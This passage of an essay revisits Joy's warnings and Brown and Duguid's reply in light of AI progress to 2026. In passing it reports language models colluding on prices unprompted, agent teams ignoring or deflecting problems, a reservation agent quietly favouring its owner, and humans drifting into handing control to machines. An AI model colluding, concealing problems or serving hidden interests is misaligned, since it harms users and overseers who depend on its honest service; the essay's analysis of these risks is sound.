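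Joy proposed treaties, inspections and an oath, which refutes the charge that he gave little thought to a response. He had also raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up through its work with Pugwash. Brown and Duguid include governments and professional networks in their own list of social forces, so Joy was asking for more of the forces they said he could not see. A fairer complaint would be that he gave little reason to expect companies and governments to agree.

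### Brakes on artificial intelligence

Several of the restraints on that list now apply to artificial intelligence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Their worries were mostly about water, electricity, noise and land. Some of the votes were only advisory, including nine of the 38 measures counted by September in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). Like the food boycotts, these votes concern a different harm from the one that Joy's successors fear. They could still slow the technology if enough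 places joined in, just as coal producers helped to slow nuclear power for reasons of their own.

Companies can also restrain themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says the risks depend on the people who build AI and on "the societies that govern it", a view close to co-evolution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Such restraint before an accident is rare, but this delay seems to have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought this estimate slightly too low. Anthropic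 is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on more capable ones. Lifland expected this rule to have a larger effect if developers kept to it throughout, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

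## The argument that the dangerous machines were far off

In 2000, Brown and Duguid believed that the dangers Joy described were decades away. If so, delaying a technology by a few weeks would hardly matter. They thought Joy had skipped most of the steps needed to reach those dangers, like the futurists who count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". They had already repeated this joke in "Agents and Angels", the second chapter of *The Social Life of Information*, as a saying about computer scientists, who suppose that scale hardly matters after the first steps. They used it there to warn that a program that succeeds at a narrow task may still fail at a broad one.

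In the reply, Brown and Duguid accused Joy of three leaps: from genetic engineering to a "white plague", from simulations to out-of-control nanotechnology, and from replicating peptides to a robot species. The leap to a plague is the shortest, because germs already exist and copy themselves. Brown and Duguid never say which steps between genetic engineering and a plague are hard. They mostly invented the leap from peptides. Joy had cited a report in *Nature* about a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, that helps to make copies of itself. He took it as a hint that self-replication might be more widespread than people thought and harder to control. His robot species comes from a different passage and starts from an intelligent robot. In 2001 Brown and Duguid moved the peptide to a note, where they said only that part of Joy's reasoning "seems" to rest on it.

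The criticism is still useful, but only because it helps a reader look for missing steps. It cannot show how long any of them will take. In the 2001 version, Brown and Duguid admitted that explosive growth sometimes happens, as it did on the web after the release of the Mosaic browser, though seldom where anyone has predicted it.

### Nanotechnology

The argument that the dangerous machines were far off has held up best for nanotechnology. Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler had worked with Brown and Duguid at PARC, where they built design software for molecular machines and simulated the results. Brown and Duguid accepted that the simulations showed such devices were possible in theory. But nobody had laid out a detailed route from a simulation to a working device, and they thought useful systems were probably decades away.

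The 20 years Joy gave for the breakthrough to assemblers ended in 2020. Chemists have made simple molecular machines, and three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, but nobody has built anything like Drexler's general-purpose assembler.

Brown and Duguid stressed in 2001 that a self-replicating machine, even if someone built one, would depend on its environment and so would not necessarily overrun the world. They described an Australasian seaweed that was spreading over the sea floor off France and California, helped by the absence of predators. Artificial replicators would be much more fragile, since, as Merkle put it, they "function in carefully controlled artificial environments". A replicator can also be too successful. The first lesson for a virus is "Don't be too efficient", because a virus that kills its hosts too quickly destroys its means of spreading.

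This is a good answer to the fear of a laboratory accident releasing gray goo, because a machine that needs special conditions would stop working outside them. It is less convincing about a plague, because Merkle was contrasting machines with living things, which have a "marvelous adaptability" from evolution, and a bioweapon would begin with a living thing. A virus also does not have to be mild to persist. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but it takes years and spreads in the meantime.

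Scientists have since raised a similar concern to gray goo in biology. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned that bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules might escape both predators and immune systems. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away and urged scientists not to make them.

### Bots and robots

Brown and Duguid argued that bots, the software agents that search, trade or negotiate for people, were inept at work that calls for judgment, discretion, initiative or tacit understanding (know-how that people have but can't put into words). They also argued that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that without learning they would have no common sense. Toyota had invested heavily in robots but was apparently considering replacing them with people on many production lines.

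Brown and Duguid attributed all these failings to machines' lack of a social existence, since people learn to speak, think and judge by living among other people. They therefore expected machines to get better at what they already did well, such as sorting and searching data, without becoming more human. Because people are bad at those tasks, machines would complement them rather than compete with them. Artificial life would be no threat to society at least until machines could "survive a committee meeting, join a union, pass a law, engineer a cartel" and do other things that people do together.

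The argument's weak point is its step from people to machines. Even if everyone who has common sense acquired it through social life, that does not show that a machine could not acquire it in some other way.

In 2001 Brown and Duguid said they had even graver doubts about Joy's "small step" from one intelligent robot to a robot species. They cited the Humanoids 2000 conference at MIT, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five. A rating of zero is very hard to defend for something that might happen *eventually*. But doubt about the small step was reasonable for robots with bodies, which need mines, factories and suppliers before they can multiply. That doubt does not apply to software, because anyone with enough computers can run ten thousand copies of a program.

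### "Agents and Angels"

Most of the evidence for these claims about bots is in the book. When Brown and Duguid wrote "Agents and Angels", one study predicted that by 2005 at least a quarter of computer users would let personal agents anticipate their needs. They called themselves great admirers of agents, but they wanted to know what agents could do at the time.

Brown and Duguid tried Sherlock, a Macintosh tool that sent a query to several search engines at once. They searched for "knobot", a word for a software agent that gathers knowledge, and quickly got 51 hits, which took about an hour to check. Fourteen led to a single document in which the word was more or less irrelevant, and eleven led to a file that could not be found on the computers listed as holding it. Ten more were repeats or exact copies. Four led to two chapters of a Stanford report on agents, which seem to have been the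 best results. Brown and Duguid conceded that one crude search proves little. Better ranking of results soon fixed much of the problem without giving search engines any social abilities.

Brown and Duguid gave more space to shopping agents. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab and two colleagues had divided the work of these agents into recommending products, comparing merchants and negotiating. Amazon already made useful recommendations, but they became less appealing when customers learned that publishers had paid for some of its endorsements. Agents that compared prices also worked, at least for standardised goods such as new books. Brown and Duguid worried that these agents, which could not assess quality or service, would drive both out of the market. True negotiating agents did not yet exist.

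Negotiation was the hardest of the three jobs, they argued, because people who negotiate are also looking after their relations with one another. Most negotiation does not involve a price. People in a conversation settle whose turn it is with a glance or a pause, and strangers on a crowded pavement work out how to pass each other without speaking. People also change their minds as they negotiate. The anthropologist Jean Lave found that shoppers who set out with lists and came home talking about best buys had kept changing their goals, and even their rules, in the supermarket. Someone who is in the right may still back down to preserve a relationship. Bots had no relationships to preserve, and in experiments at IBM and MIT they fought fierce price wars, drove human suppliers out of the market and made profits swing wildly.

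Brown and Duguid also asked whom an agent serves. American Airlines had run a reservation system that was supposed to find every available flight but quietly favoured the airline's own. A user is unlikely to detect such a bias in a complicated program, or to tell a corrupt agent from an incompetent one. Making agents more independent would add to the problem, because bots would have "autonomy without accountability", while their owners might have "accountability without control".

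Brown and Duguid reissued the book in 2017 with a new introduction to every chapter, including this one, and the writer David Weinberger introduced the edition as a whole. Weinberger (2017), in *The social life of info*, judged that the book "stands up well". He praised its account of photocopier repairers, who learned more from one another's stories than from manuals, and none of his reasons concerned agents.

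### The predictions in 2026

Machines can now do most of what Brown and Duguid said they could not. In 2001 they listed natural language processing among things forever just around the next corner. Language models now hold conversations on almost any subject. Their improvement was uncomfortably close to counting from three to a million, since it came largely from developers making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power.

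The claim about learning was proved wrong earlier. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly by playing against itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In *Commencement address for John Seely Brown*, Brown (2018) told graduates at RAND that the victory "altered my very sense of what now might be possible" and that for him it marked the beginning of the twenty-first century.

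It is less clear whether models have common sense. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary questions. Even so, a person who got easy questions wrong this often would not seem to have much common sense.

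Machines have also made progress on the list of social feats. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm agents tended to do better. The competition showed that software can negotiate, but the advantage of warmth supports Brown and Duguid's view that negotiation involves more than matching supply and demand.

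Language models also proved able to engineer a cartel. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let language models set prices in simulated markets. The models soon arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The bots in the IBM and MIT experiments had instead undercut one another ruinously.

Machines can get through committee meetings, but they show some of the same faults as people. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents working in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did.

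Brown and Duguid's doubts about physical robots have held up longer. They wrote that robots were a long way from being good dance partners, and in 2001 they narrowed this to "free-form" dancing. In January 2025 humanoid robots danced alongside people on Chinese state television, but the robots followed a set routine. That year the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen before, though they still made frequent mistakes. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, where they have to judge when to yield to pedestrians and when to go. These are large advances on 2000, but robots still handle objects much less capably than language models handle words.

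Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* also defends the claim about tacit knowledge, arguing that generative AI cannot capture such knowledge because it learns from documented data. The argument is less convincing for systems that also learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo did. But nobody has written down everything a good nurse or mechanic knows, and a machine trained only on written accounts of the job will miss some of it.

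One part of Brown and Duguid's reasoning has held up better than their predictions. They said that common sense comes from social life, and language models did get theirs from society, though indirectly, by training on what people had written. Brown now makes a similar point. *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, proposes that people and AI reason together and describes AI systems as "products of human cognition embedded at every level". Brown and Duguid's mistake in 2000 was to assume that a machine would have to join society to learn from it.

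Brown has kept his belief that people and machines complement each other. Kehler and colleagues do not deny "the awesome abilities of AI acting alone", but expect the greatest benefits from combining it with human creativity and wisdom. In 2018 Brown described how playing AlphaGo rekindled Lee's passion for the game and gave him new ideas, but Lee retired the following year and said one reason was that AI had become an opponent nobody could defeat. "Agents and Angels" presented complementarity mainly as advice to designers, who would generally do better to build machines that complement people than machines that replace them. The reply used this advice as reassurance. But it is reassuring only if companies follow it, and a company that can save money by replacing its staff may not.

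### Danger without a social life

Even if machines had never learned to talk or bargain, they could still have been dangerous. A virus has no social ties, and neither did the program that erased 30,000 legitimate messages from internet discussion groups one night in September 1996, an episode Brown and Duguid recount in "Agents and Angels", a chapter of their book. In that chapter, bots are dangerous because they lack social ties. As one researcher explained, the bots in the price wars did so much damage because they were not under the constraints that normally moderate people's behaviour. Yet in the reply, published only weeks after the book, Brown and Duguid treat the same lack of social ties as a reason machines are safe.

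The two positions are compatible if they concern different dangers. A bot with no social ties can wreck a market without being able to organise a rebellion. Brown and Duguid's list is therefore a reasonable answer to the robot armies of science fiction, which would have to cooperate to defeat human society. But a machine that can raise money better than a professional canvasser might persuade people to do the organising, so it would not need to join a union or pass a law itself.

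Joy took from Kaczynski the idea that people could drift into dependence on machines without the machines rebelling. Kaczynski denied that people would hand over power voluntarily or that the machines would seize it. He expected the decisions that keep society running to become too complex for people to make, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about people merging with robots, an idea he seemed at peace with, but the drift Kaczynski described would also happen through people gradually getting used to change.

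Social ties offer little protection here, because dependence spreads through them. A firm adopts a system because its competitors have, and its staff stop practising a skill that their colleagues no longer expect of them. The machine needs no social skills for this to happen, since people choose to use it. "Agents and Angels" helps to explain why they would. Brown and Duguid observe that customers put their pay into a cash machine they do not understand, because they trust the bank behind it and the institutions that regulate the bank. Such trust is often deserved, but it also means that people can come to depend on a machine without judging the machine itself.

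Kaczynski considered a second possibility, in which people keep control of the machines but the large systems belong to a tiny elite. Brown and Duguid ask whom an agent serves, and this possibility raises the same question about a whole society. Even if the machines were perfectly obedient, the danger would remain, because they might be obeying someone else.

In November 2026 leaders of the AI industry argued in public about handing decisions to machines. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both supported keeping people in charge. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei,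 called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

The distinction is clear for a single car but harder to maintain as the tasks add up. In Kaczynski's account, nobody decides to let machines govern, but the tasks people delegate come to include most of the work of governing. Democratic control can stop this only while people can still take the work back, which requires keeping staff who could do it without the machine. Competition gives every organisation a reason to dismiss them.
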